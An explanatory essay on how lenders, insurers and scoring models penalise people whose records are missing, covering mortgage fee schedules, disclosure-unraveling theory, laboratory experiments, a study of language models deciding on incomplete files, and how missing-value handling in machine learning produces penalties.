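# Penalties for Opting Out: How AI Scoring Treats People Whose Data Is Missing

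## Kinds of missing record, and what counts as a penalty

Lenders, insurers, landlords, employers and government agencies judge people partly from records, such as credit files, driving data, background checks and social media accounts. Statistical and machine-learning models now do much of this work, and every such model needs some way of handling people whose records are missing. A missing record is any information that a decision-maker looks for about a person and does not find, whatever the reason. An opt-out penalty occurs when the missing record itself leaves the person worse off than everything else known about them would justify. Strictly, opting out means choosing not to let someone collect, share or use a record, where the rules allow it, but many people who face the penalty never made such a choice.

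Mortgages are an example with published prices. Suppose two buyers have the same job, income and savings, and each wants a 30-year loan of $300,000 that covers 80% of the price of a house. One has a credit score of 790, and the other has always paid in cash and has no score. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, charges the lender a one-off fee that varies with the score. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets the fee for the first buyer at 0.375% of the loan, or $1,125. It puts a loan with no score in the lowest band, for scores of 639 and below, where the fee is 2.75%, or $8,250. Lenders generally pass the fee on to the buyer.

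The same empty file can cost a household $7,125 or nothing. Fannie Mae waives the fee for some buyers, including first-time buyers with incomes up to the local median. If the cash-paying buyer applies with a spouse who has a score of 790, Fannie Mae ignores the missing score and prices the loan on the spouse's score alone.

### What a score is

A credit score is a prediction of how likely someone is to repay on time, usually on a scale from 300 to 850. A company calculates it by applying a formula to the person's credit report, the borrowing history that credit bureaus compile from lenders and debt collectors. *What is a credit score?*, a page by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists typical factors, which include payment history, current debt, the number and age of accounts, recent applications, and any bankruptcy or foreclosure. Nobody has just one score, because the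 result depends on the formula, the bureau and the day.

Scores are used beyond credit and, broadly, include any number or grade that a model computes to predict how a person will behave or what they will cost. CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) names employers, landlords, casinos, shops that screen for returns fraud and agencies that decide on government assistance among the buyers of reports and risk scores. The range of data has also widened. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Updates List of Consumer Reporting Companies for 2025* (2025), car insurers may use driving behaviour collected from phones or vehicles, and employment reports may contain social media data.

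*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) uses the term base features for the facts a decision-maker has about everyone, before any optional data. In the paper's running example, a health insurer asks all applicants for their age and state of residence, which are base features, and offers them a fitness app, whose data is optional. A side channel, by contrast, is a source that reveals something about a person without that person disclosing it, such as friends' data or writing style.

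### Five ways a record can be missing

Some records were never created. An adult who has never borrowed may be credit invisible, meaning that no nationwide US credit bureau holds a credit record on them. Others have a thin file, a record with too few entries to support a confident judgement. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) estimates that 7 million people are credit invisible and 25 million have a thin file and no score. A record can be missing for an innocent reason. For example, a company that specialises in insurance claims will probably hold nothing on someone who has never made a claim.

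Other people refuse to hand over a record. Many car insurers run telematics programmes, which track driving through a phone app or a device in the car, and Maryland law mostly forbids insurers to make participation a condition of cover. Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) found that policyholders had enrolled about 13% of policies in 2023 at the 16 surveyed insurers with such programmes. The holders of the other 87% will include people who never considered enrolling as well as people who refused.

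A record may also exist but not be linked to its owner. Credit bureaus hold pieces of people's credit histories that they have not matched to the person's main file. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) calls these fragment files. A person whose history is split this way can look like a newcomer to credit. Similarly, an identity check may find a name and an address but too little else to confirm that they belong together.

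Some records are missing because the law allows their removal. Americans generally have no right to delete accurate, current information from a credit report just because it is unfavourable, but there are exceptions. For example, victims of human trafficking can have adverse items removed, which may leave them with a clean file or a nearly empty one.

The last kind of missing record is information a person shares publicly. A job applicant may have locked their social media accounts or never opened any. In either case, an employer who checks social media as part of screening finds nothing to read.

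These categories describe why a record is missing, but a decision-maker usually sees only an empty field. Capital One's *Your Credit Score and the Price You Pay for Credit*, a notice for applicants without a score, says that the bureaus "may not have enough information" to calculate one. That wording covers a person who never borrowed, one who stopped borrowing years ago and one whose file the bureau failed to match. Legal removal is even harder to spot, because visibly marking the deletion would defeat its purpose. When a search finds no social media account, the decision-maker cannot tell whether the applicant has none or uses another name.

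Even careful researchers with good data can miscount the people who have no record. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 11.0% of US adults had been credit invisible in 2010, meaning that they had no credit record. Kambara's correction cut that to 5.8%, so roughly half of those people did have one. The first estimate was too high largely because the earlier dataset had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

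A lender can sometimes find out why a credit record is missing, but knowing the cause does not always lead to gentler treatment. Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025) requires the lender to check that a blank report did not result from ordering it with the wrong name, address or Social Security number. A credit report can also show that a file is frozen, meaning that its owner has blocked outsiders from seeing it. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) makes a loan ineligible if the borrower's data is frozen at two or more bureaus, while a borrower with no score at all may still qualify with other evidence, such as a history of paying rent. Yet the CFPB urges people who are not shopping for credit to freeze their files as a protection against fraud. A buyer can lift the freeze before applying, so the rule mainly hurts people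 who forget or choose not to.

### Worse than what?

Whether an outcome is a penalty depends on what it is compared with. Three obvious comparisons are what people who share their data get, what the same person would get by sharing, and what the base features alone would predict. The same person's outcome can be a penalty by one of these comparisons and not by another.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers of the same age, in the same town, with the same car. (The numbers are invented.) Forty drive carefully and cost the insurer $700 a year each. Sixty drive carelessly and cost $1,200 each. The average is $1,000, which is the best prediction for each driver from base features alone. Half of the drivers share their driving data: 30 careful ones and 20 careless ones, who cost $900 on average. The 50 who refuse include only 10 careful drivers and cost $1,100 on average. The insurer charges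 each sharer what that driver is likely to cost. It can't do this for the refusers, so it charges them all the same price.

Ana and Ben both refuse. Ana drives carefully and Ben does not. The insurer might charge refusers their group's average, $1,100, or the $1,000 that base features predict.

| Driver and price | Against the sharers' average ($900) | Against the driver's own price after sharing | Against base features alone ($1,000) |
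|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays $1,100 | $200 more | $400 more | $100 more |
| Ben pays $1,100 | $200 more | $100 less | $100 more |
| Ana pays $1,000 | $100 more | $300 more | no difference |
| Ben pays $1,000 | $100 more | $200 less | no difference |

Ben pays $1,100, which is a penalty compared with what sharers pay, but he would have paid even more if he had shared his data. Ana pays $1,000 and would save a lot by sharing, though the insurer has not added any charge for her not sharing.

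From here on, a penalty means a worse outcome than the base features alone would predict. For a price, it is the difference

f(b, blank) − E[Y | b]

where f(b, blank) is what the decision-maker charges a person with base features b and no optional record, and E[Y | b] is the average cost of everyone with those base features. "Everyone" matters. Averaging over the refusers alone would give $1,100, and the penalty would vanish by definition.

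The other two comparisons are useful, but each mixes the effect of the missing record with something else. Drivers who share their data may be better drivers, and what Ana or Ben would pay after sharing depends on a record the insurer has never seen. Sharing is also a gamble, since in Maryland in 2023 the telematics score raised the premium on 23.6% of enrolled policies and lowered it on 31%.

A drawback of this definition is that it counts a surcharge as a penalty even when the surcharge is statistically accurate. The $1,100 price is accurate because refusers as a group do cost that much in the example. Whether an accurate surcharge is also unfair is a separate question. The definition also doesn't cover everything that can happen to a refuser. If an insurer learns about Ana's driving from another source and raises her price for what it learns, it has charged her for an inference about her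 driving and may have added nothing for the missing record.

Leemann and colleagues compared ordinary models with models that used only base features on eight real datasets. They found that people with missing data got predictions up to almost 20% worse than their base features justified. In six of the datasets, the researchers created the blanks themselves, removing values with a probability that depended on the value itself. The figure is good evidence of how a model can treat missing data but weak evidence of what insurers charge.

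Market prices are usually too coarse for this test. MoneyGeek, a price-comparison site, gives an average car insurance premium of $1,225 a year for drivers with no credit history, $740 for those with good credit and $1,759 for those with poor credit. Neither gap is a penalty in the sense used here, which would require comparing drivers with no credit history to the average for all similar drivers, regardless of credit. Prices also vary by insurer. For the same driver with no credit history, GEICO charges $68 a month and Allstate charges $136.

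Fannie Mae's fee is an exception because it can be judged without knowing that average. A buyer with no score pays the highest fee for a loan of that kind. This is above the average, and therefore a penalty, unless every buyer with the same income and deposit would also score 639 or less. Eligibility rules, however, can benefit a buyer with no score. For loans that a human underwriter assesses, a fixed-rate borrower generally needs a score of at least 620, but this minimum does not apply when no borrower on the loan has a score. The borrower without one must meet other requirements instead, including a limit on debt payments of 36% of income.

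### Penalties and discounts

Companies that reward customers for sharing data often call the reward a discount. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA say that their telematics programmes never raise a premium, while Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers charge more for poor driving.

An insurer penalizes drivers for refusing to share data if it charges them more than their base features predict, whether it calls the difference a surcharge or a discount. Suppose base features predict a price of $1,000. One insurer lists that price and adds $100 for drivers who refuse to share. Another lists $1,100 and takes off $100 for drivers who agree. Both charge sharers $1,000 and refusers $1,100, so both impose a $100 penalty. A genuine discount would leave the refuser's price at $1,000 and lower the sharer's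 to $900.

Leemann and colleagues note that many countries forbid insurers to raise the base premium for people who withhold data but allow bonuses for those who take part. However, Peiris, Jeong and Zou (2025), in *Development of Telematics Safety Scores in Accordance with Regulatory Compliance*, point out that an insurer can comply with a proposed New York rule against raising premiums because of telematics data and still raise the base premium for all policies to pay for the discounts.

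In the example of the invented drivers, a scheme that contains only discounts can charge Ana more than the open surcharge did. Suppose the 30 careful sharers pay $700 each and everyone else, including the careless sharers, pays the list price. The 100 drivers cost the insurer $100,000 in total, so to break even it must collect $79,000 from the other 70, or about $1,129 each. The calculation assumes that nobody switches insurer or starts driving better. Peiris and colleagues found in their own model that the rule could work as intended, without raising premiums for high-risk drivers, when good drivers were much more likely than bad ones to sign up.

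California has tried to cover both forms. Its privacy law, quoted in Carter's *The Optimal Opt-In Option*, bars businesses from using discounts or penalties to charge people different prices for exercising their privacy rights, but permits a difference that is "reasonably related" to the value of the person's data to the business. The law's effect therefore depends largely on how a company calculates that value. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) focuses on unraveling, a process through which a modest reward for the first volunteers may later become a penalty for the last holdouts.

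## Why silence is read as bad news

Unraveling begins with the people who have the best records. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument independently in 1981. They were writing about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, but the reasoning applies to anyone who can show or withhold a record. It requires only that the decision-maker can work out an average, not that they suspect or dislike secretive people.

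### Five borrowers

Suppose five borrowers look identical to a lender, with the same income, the same town and the same size of loan. Their chances of defaulting are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each borrower knows their own risk and holds a document that proves it. The lender charges for the default risk it expects. If nobody shows their document, it expects the average risk of 6% from everyone, which adds $600 to the cost of a $10,000 loan.

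| Round | Borrowers still silent | Charge for silence | Who now discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% ($600) | 2% and 4% |
| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% ($800) | 6% |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% ($900) | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% ($1,000) | nobody |

In the first round, the borrowers at 2% and 4% save money by disclosing. The borrower at 6% would pay the same either way and stays silent. But the silent group is now riskier on average, so the lender raises its charge to that group to 8%, and the 6% borrower has a reason to disclose too.

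For the borrower at 8%, silence saves $200 in the first round, saves nothing in the second and costs $100 in the third. Nothing about the borrower changes between rounds, so the difference comes entirely from what other people disclosed.

The rounds make the logic easier to follow, but borrowers who can think ahead will disclose at once. A silent group with mixed risks can't last, because the lender would charge every member for the group's average risk, and the safest member could save money by disclosing. That leaves only the riskiest borrower, who pays the same either way.

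Base features alone predict a risk of 6% for all five, so by the definition used here the penalty for silence is 4 percentage points, or $400. Only one person pays it, and the charge matches that person's risk exactly. Unraveling takes away people's privacy and the riskier borrowers' cheap loans, but it overcharges people only when one of the argument's conditions fails.

### What the argument takes for granted

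One condition for unraveling is that disclosure is free. Suppose it costs the equivalent of 1.5 percentage points, in fees, time or dislike of being watched. The first two rounds go as before, but the 8% borrower would then pay 9.5% in total to disclose and only 9% to stay silent. Unraveling stops there, with two borrowers silent. If the cost is 3.5 points, only the 2% borrower discloses. Peppet cites a study of car auctions on eBay, where sellers readily post photographs because they are cheap, but disclose less as the cost of disclosing rises.

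The lender must also be able to verify the record. If the borrowers could forge it, all five would claim a risk of 2%. The lender would learn nothing from the claims and would go back to charging everyone 6%.

The lender has to know that the record exists and draw the right conclusion when a borrower does not show it. In another of Peppet's examples, restaurants did not usually post their health reports until the law required it, apparently because diners did not realise the restaurants had them. Some missing facts are also hard to interpret. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in the United States before nutrition labels became compulsory, and found that low-fat dressings consistently carried labels while fattier ones did not. A shopper could tell that an unlabelled dressing was probably fattier than the labelled ones, but not whether it was moderately or very fatty.

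A lender that misjudges silence loses money. If it still charges 6% after the two safest borrowers have disclosed, it collects $600 from each of the three who haven't, but they cost it $800 on average. Any lender that sets prices from its own past losses will eventually notice that loans without the document lose money, and it can correct its price without a theory of anyone's motives.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats all such frictions as a single cost or benefit of disclosing that varies from person to person and that the receiver cannot see. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for unraveling and shows that uncertainty about the cost, not just its level, can lead people to systematically disclose bad news.

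People may also have non-financial reasons to withhold information. Peppet describes a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to US colleges, many of which did not require scores from the SAT, a standard admissions test. Applicants with the highest scores disclosed them, but African-American and female applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores. The researchers suggested that they might regard the test as biased. An admissions officer who read every missing score as a low one would have misjudged these applicants.

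### People with nothing to show

The condition that matters most for missing records is that everyone can disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, modelled what happens when some people have nothing to disclose and cannot prove that they have nothing. Peppet illustrates this problem with a seller who does not know how many oranges are in a crate. If the seller says nothing, a buyer cannot tell whether the seller does not know the number or is hiding that the crate is half empty.

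Suppose a decision-maker cares about a trait, such as reliability, that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely people differ. A share q of people have no record, for reasons unrelated to the trait, so they are average as a group. Everyone else has a record and can show it for free. The decision-maker judges each silent person to be kσ below the mean. The task is to find the k that makes this judgment correct on average.

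People with records disclose them if their trait is better than the decision-maker assumes of the silent. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of people:

- those with no record, who make up a share q of the population and are average;
- those with a record more than kσ below the mean, who make up a share (1−q)Φ(−k), where Φ(−k) is the proportion of a bell curve lying that far down.

Only the people hiding bad records pull the group's average below the mean. Measured in standard deviations, their combined shortfall is (1−q)φ(k), where φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k. Spread over everyone who is silent, this shortfall must equal k, which gives

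k[q + (1−q)Φ(−k)] = (1−q)φ(k)

The equation has one solution for each value of q. The last column of the table converts k to dollars for an insurer whose customers' annual costs have a standard deviation of $200, an invented figure.

| Share with no record (q) | k | Record-holders who stay silent | Silent people who truly have no record | Extra charge for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 39% | 72% | $55 |
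| 10% | 0.90 | 18% | 38% | $180 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 7% | 23% | $297 |

In every row, the people with no record cost the insurer an average amount and have done nothing to invite suspicion. Only the share of people who have records changes. When half the population has no record, most silent people are innocent. When only 2% have none, more than three-quarters of the silent are hiding something, and the innocent minority pays more because of them. The penalty for silence grows as records become universal, which matters in a country where the number of people without credit records is falling.

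The charge for silence in Dye's model is an opt-out penalty, though a statistically accurate one. As records spread, fewer people pay a penalty they don't deserve, and fewer are left to complain about it, but each of them pays more. The total burden still falls. Among 100 customers, it drops from about $2,760 for the 50 without records in the first row to about $590 for the two in the last row.

These figures depend on the assumption that having no record is unrelated to the trait. The penalty for silence will be smaller if people without records are safer than average, perhaps because they have never made a claim, and larger if they are riskier. Better inference from other data can also change σ and q.

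Dye's model fits some missing records much better than others. It describes driving data well, because an insurer cannot tell whether a customer without a driving score refused to be tracked or never had a suitable phone. It fits credit files less well, because a lender gets the file from a credit bureau, and a borrower can withhold a bad one only by freezing it, which the lender can see. The model assumes that lenders cannot tell people who have no record from people who are hiding a bad one, but here they usually can. If Fannie Mae's fee schedule puts a buyer with no score in the lowest band, unraveling is unlikely to be the main reason.

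### Why consent may not protect privacy

Peppet applied this theory to personal data when sharing verified data was becoming easy. He argues that for most of the previous century, firms learned about people mainly by sorting them, using whatever information they could collect. Cheap sensors and digital records let people signal instead, by handing over proof of how they drive, exercise or pay their bills. He imagines each person holding a "personal prospectus", a verified collection of their records that they can share with a click.

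Privacy law has mostly tried to give people more control over their data. Scholars have proposed property rights in personal information, new grounds for suing companies that leak it, and stricter rules on notice and consent. Peppet does not object to these proposals, but he thinks none of them can stop unraveling, because unraveling depends on people having that control. An insurer can offer a driver money for a driving log only if the driver can release it. Once enough others have accepted the offer, the driver can still refuse, but refusing becomes expensive.

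Better-informed consent does not solve the problem either. Many privacy scholars want it, complaining that people click through notices without reading them. But the 8% borrower above fully understands the situation and still discloses, because by the third round silence costs more. Fair information practice codes require organisations to be open about the data they collect and to keep it secure, but they all allow voluntary disclosure.

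Peppet makes the more radical claim that voluntary disclosure can itself be a harm. He recalls a student who was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling employers in interviews that she did not want children within five years. Other female candidates then felt pressure to offer the same assurance, or to lie, even though nobody had asked them and they were formally free to stay silent. A biometrics executive whose company was installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León described a commercial version of this pressure: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

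Peppet acknowledges the serious objection that privacy in these markets costs people with good records money. When all five borrowers stay silent, the one with a 2% risk pays $400 too much, and the one with a 10% risk pays $400 too little. A critic can reasonably ask why a careful driver should subsidise a careless one's privacy. Peppet replies that coerced disclosure also does harm, but he admits that the harm is hard to define. The objection is also much weaker in Dye's model, where many of the people penalised for silence have no bad record to hide.

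The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2012, agreed that the consent model had failed and suggested lowering the stakes of disclosure. Health privacy, for example, matters less when insurers cannot refuse anyone because of an existing illness. Silence could still be read as bad news, but the inference would do less harm. He also proposed that companies and governments that demand openness from individuals should have to be more open about the data they gather.

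Peppet mostly doubts that unraveling will stop by itself, because costs are falling and insurers are sophisticated enough to infer bad news from silence. He thinks social norms protect gossip and nudity better than they protect information with economic value. He also thinks customers will rarely be able to plead ignorance, because an insurer knows that they know how they drive.

This last step is too quick. Dye's model depends on what people can prove, and people may know something they can't prove. A buyer who has always paid in cash knows that they pay their bills, but has no record that a lender will accept. Peppet's point holds when a device or an app can create the missing record within weeks, but a credit history takes years to build, and some people without one would gladly disclose but can't.

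The prediction has also had time to come true in car insurance. In 2014, when policies with tracking devices were new, the economist George Akerlof told a German newspaper that he expected careful drivers to adopt the devices first. He expected insurance without them to become steadily more expensive, until people who refused might be unable to get cover at all (quoted in Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025, *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*). Nine years later, insurers with such programmes in Maryland had enrolled only about 13% of policies. This is far from full disclosure, but it doesn't show which of the conditions failed. Drivers may dislike being tracked, fear a higher premium, or not have thought about it.

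### Who stays silent in the laboratory

Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Benndorf and colleagues gave each person in a group of six the role of a worker with a known productivity: 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 or 200. Workers who disclosed their productivity earned that amount minus a fee. Workers who stayed silent earned the average productivity of all the silent workers in the group. A computer calculated the wages, so there was no employer who could misjudge the silent workers. In theory, everyone except the least productive worker should disclose.

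The researchers set the fee at either 100 or 28 and varied what participants could see. In some groups, people decided without knowing what the others were doing. In the rest, they had five minutes to watch one another's current choices, see what each option would pay and change their minds as often as they liked. The study compared 44 groups.

| Fee for disclosing | Could participants see others' choices? | Disclosure among the five who should disclose | Groups that unraveled completely |
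|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 55% | 0% |
| 100 | Yes | 67% | 42% |
| 28 | No | 78% | 30% |
| 28 | Yes | 95% | 73% |

The first row resembles the result of the team's earlier experiment, published in 2015, in which just over 50% of participants disclosed against a prediction of 83.3%. The researchers attribute the gap to people thinking only a few steps ahead. With the high fee, the most productive worker has a simple choice, because disclosing earns 507 and the average for the whole group is 483. The next worker would earn 482 by disclosing, so gains only if the top worker also discloses and lowers the average of those who stay silent. Each worker further down has to anticipate one more disclosure.

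The worker with a productivity of 448 needs the longest chain of reasoning, and none of the 11 people in this role disclosed when the fee was high and choices were hidden. Their silence may not have been a mistake. Disclosure would have paid them 348, while silence would have paid 324 if everyone more productive had disclosed, but 386 if just the worker at 510 had also stayed silent. More than half of the workers at 510 did. Incomplete unraveling can therefore sustain itself, because each reasonably productive worker who stays silent raises the pay of others who do the same.

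Lower fees clearly increased disclosure. The evidence that visibility increased it is weaker, and when only the high-fee results are compared, the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the bottom row is a reason not to take much comfort from the others. When the fee was low and people could watch the payoff for staying silent fall in real time, nearly everyone who was supposed to disclose did. An app that shows drivers the discount they are missing is closer to those conditions than to the ones in the first row.

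### Who trusts silence

The computer in that experiment never gave silent people the benefit of the doubt, but human receivers often do. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played both parts, with a new random pairing after every round. A sender held a piece of information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't shown. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and treated undisclosed information as better than it was.

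The researchers also asked participants what they believed. Senders who expected lenient receivers withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Senders withheld information because it worked, but it worked less well when participants got repeated feedback on how each round had turned out. That feedback moved them closer to the theoretical prediction.

Lenders and insurers get more feedback on their judgments than diners do. Someone choosing a restaurant may never learn what an unposted hygiene report contained, but a car insurer can compare the claims of thousands of customers who refused tracking with the claims of those who accepted. The laboratory evidence of leniency is therefore a poor guide to large companies that price from data. It probably applies better to people who rarely make such judgments, such as a landlord with one flat to let.

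Evidence from real markets is similarly mixed. Benndorf and colleagues review several studies in which disclosure was far from complete. Business schools publicised the rankings where they did well, and restaurants were more likely to post hygiene results when the results were good. House sellers cut their asking prices only after they were required to disclose energy efficiency, and those who had not disclosed it before made larger cuts. This suggests that buyers had not fully treated silence as a sign of poor efficiency.

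### When refusal looks worse than the truth

By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it’s better to reveal* (2016) describes seven experiments which found that people judge others harshly for declining to answer a question. Leslie John of Harvard Business School led the experiments, with Kate Barasz and Michael Norton as co-authors.

In one experiment, 126 participants chose between two potential dates. One had answered "frequently" to unflattering questions, including whether they had ever failed to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The other had ticked "Choose not to answer". Participants preferred the one who had answered "frequently" by 64% to 36%. In a hiring version, one candidate admitted that their lowest exam grade was an F and the other declined to say. Participants chose the candidate with the F 89% of the time, even though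 they guessed that the other candidate's grade was higher.

Unraveling cannot explain this, because in the theory a silent person is treated no worse than the person with the worst record. Here people preferred the worst possible answer to no answer, even though they believed the hidden answer was better. The Harvard Gazette (2016) reports that the preference held even when participants learned that the withheld facts were less unpleasant than the admitted ones. John's explanation is that people distrust someone who refuses a direct question, so they treat the refusal as evidence about character as well as about the grade.

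Two further experiments separated refusing to answer from simply having answers missing. Participants rated three potential dates: one who answered everything, one who declined two questions, and one whose answers were partly missing because of a supposed computer glitch. They were most interested in the first person and least interested in the one who had refused. Unlike an interviewer, a scoring model that receives only an empty field usually can't distinguish a refusal from an accidental gap.

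People also misjudge how their own silence will look. John's team asked some participants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana and that an employer had asked about drug use. About 70% chose not to answer, although participants in the role of employer preferred applicants who admitted it. The choices involved imaginary partners and applicants, with no money or job at stake, and John warned against taking the findings as advice to volunteer every embarrassing fact. The findings apply when someone has asked a direct question and expects an answer, and an insurer's invitation to install an app is a much weaker kind of question.

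### Language models as judges

Organisations can now give a whole case file to a language model and ask for a decision, which makes the model the receiver. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested several models on eligibility decisions with one to four critical facts missing. None of the incomplete files contained a fact that would disqualify the applicant. The correct response was to wait for the missing information before deciding.

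The models did reasonably well on complete files, but almost all of them were right in fewer than 35% of the incomplete cases. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, declared the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, or 68%. The smallest gaps were the hardest to notice, and Sonnet 4.5 responded correctly only 7% of the time when a single fact was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best among the unmodified models and reached 70% accuracy when four facts were missing, but it still failed to withhold a decision in most of the incomplete cases.

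No applicant in these files had refused to answer a question, so the test does not show how a model treats someone who chooses silence. The missing information still counted against applicants, with less justification than in the five-borrower example. The lender in that example raised its charge because safer borrowers had shown their documents and left the group. Sonnet 4.5 had no such group to compare applicants with, and it turned down people whose files contained nothing against them.

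## How scoring models learn from missing values, and how they can be stopped

A scoring model can penalise people for a missing record even if nobody intended it to. Developers train the model on past cases, adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to what happened. If people with a blank field had worse outcomes than similar people without one, predicting worse outcomes for people with blanks reduces the model's errors, so ordinary training produces the penalty.

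Leemann and colleagues illustrate this with invented customers of the health insurer described earlier. Three of them live in New South Wales and have the basic plan. Two use the fitness app, and their treatment costs $3,000 and $5,000. The third does not use it, and their treatment costs $64,000. A flexible model predicts the average cost of past customers who match on every field, including any left blank. It will therefore predict $64,000 for the next basic-plan customer from New South Wales who declines the app, whereas a model using only state and plan would predict $24,000, the average of all three. This example relies on a single expensive customer, but the same thing happens with thousands of customers if those who decline the app cost more on average.

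### Why the value is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin introduced what *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) calls the classical taxonomy of missing data. It has three types, which differ in what determines the chance of a blank:

- **Missing completely at random:** everyone has the same chance of a blank. For example, a server fault might wipe a random tenth of the app's records.
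- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on facts the insurer has recorded. Older customers might install the app less often, while customers of the same age who install it are no healthier than those who don't.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance also depends on something the insurer cannot see. Unfit customers might avoid the app because they are unfit.

The names are confusing, because data that is "missing at random" can be much more common in one group than in another. But it causes no penalty in a well-fitted model. Leemann and colleagues prove that if the chance of a blank depends only on the base features, then

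E[Y | b, blank] = E[Y | b]

People with a missing value cost the same on average as everyone else with the same base features, so an accurate model would treat them neutrally without special protection.

Informative missingness means that the absence of a value helps predict the outcome. For example, if older customers tend to leave a field blank, the blank helps predict costs for an insurer that ignores age, because older people cost more to treat. Once the model includes age, the blank adds nothing to the prediction. A penalty for leaving the field blank lasts only if the blank still predicts the outcome after the model accounts for all the base features.

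When people choose whether to share their data, the values are unlikely to be missing at random. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which considers asking job applicants to donate data so that auditors can check hiring systems for bias, calls it "nearly impossible" for such donations to be missing completely at random. Even a few people who hide bad records can change what a blank means for everyone else. In Dye's model, for example, the insurer cannot tell people who hide a bad record from people who have no record, so the data as a whole are missing not at random.

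### How a blank becomes a number

A formula can't multiply an empty cell, so developers have to decide what to put there. The example of 100 invented drivers from the first section shows how much this choice matters. Careful drivers cost $700 a year and careless ones $1,200. Thirty of the 50 drivers who share their data are careful, compared with 10 of the 50 who refuse. A model using only the base features predicts $1,000 for everyone, but the refusers cost $1,100 on average.

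The most direct method is a missing-value indicator, an extra column that contains 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. The model estimates a separate adjustment for rows with a 1. Here it would predict $1,100 for each refuser, a penalty of $100.

Developers often add missing-value indicators because they improve predictions. This is usually benign in medicine, where a doctor who does not order a test may have judged the patient well enough to go without it. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) extends the idea to neural networks by feeding the whole pattern of present and missing values into a second network, which summarises it for the main one. Such a model could learn that two missing values together mean something that neither means alone.

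Imputation replaces a missing value with a plausible one, such as the average. Whether this is neutral depends on the model. Suppose a careful driver scores 1 and a careless one scores 0. The sharers' average is 0.6, so the insurer enters 0.6 for every refuser. A straight-line formula fitted to all 100 drivers then predicts $1,000 for refusers, which is no penalty. Instead, it predicts $800 for careful sharers and $1,300 for careless ones, $100 too much in each case.

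A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, can undo this neutrality. No sharer has a score of exactly 0.6, so a tree can separate the refusers by testing whether the score is above 0.5 and then whether it is below 0.7. The filled-in value then identifies the refusers, and the prediction for them returns to $1,100. Leemann and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. This probably explains why, in their experiments, filling blanks with the mean or the median instead of zero left the penalties almost unchanged.

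Some tree methods accept blanks directly. XGBoost, a widely used one, learns a default branch for them. At each question, it tries sending all the blanks down one branch and then the other, and keeps the one that reduces the error more. If the question separates careful sharers from careless ones, the refusers fit better with the careless sharers, because 40 of the 50 refusers are careless. A tree that stopped there would predict $1,129 for all 70 drivers in that branch. The refusers would pay a penalty of $129, more than their own average cost justifies. Further questions could bring the prediction for the refusers back to $1,100.

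Deleting incomplete rows before training does not solve the problem. In the example, removing the refusers leaves an average cost of $900, which is too low for the drivers as a whole. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) also points out that if one group has more blanks than another, deletion removes more of its members, and the model may predict less accurately for that group.

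### Why errors about rejected people persist

Lenders can be missing outcomes as well as the facts that go into a prediction. An insurer that overcharges people who withhold data can discover its mistake from the claims of those who still buy cover, but a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. The lender can therefore learn from defaults that it has been too generous to people with blank files, but it has no way to learn that it has been too harsh. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

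Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, puts limits on what the missing outcomes could be. Suppose half of the accepted applicants of a certain kind default, and an analyst assumes that the odds of default among similar rejected applicants are between half and twice as high. The rejected applicants' default rate must then lie between one-third and two-thirds. But the calculation requires a default rate for accepted applicants of the same kind. If a lender has never accepted anyone without a score, it has no such rate, and a model trained on its loans can learn nothing about how such people repay.

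Retraining on newer loans doesn't help if those loans go to the same kinds of people. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a range of models accepts only one kind of applicant, and everyone accepted has a good outcome. The lender's data contain nothing about anyone else, however often it retrains. Rejection can also stop people from improving their records. The simulated lender in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) raises a borrower's score by one point after repayment and lowers it by one after default, but a rejected applicant's score doesn't change.

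The only direct remedy is to lend to some people the model would reject, which is expensive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data of this kind from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applications in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the loans accepted in the usual way and 66% of those approved at random.

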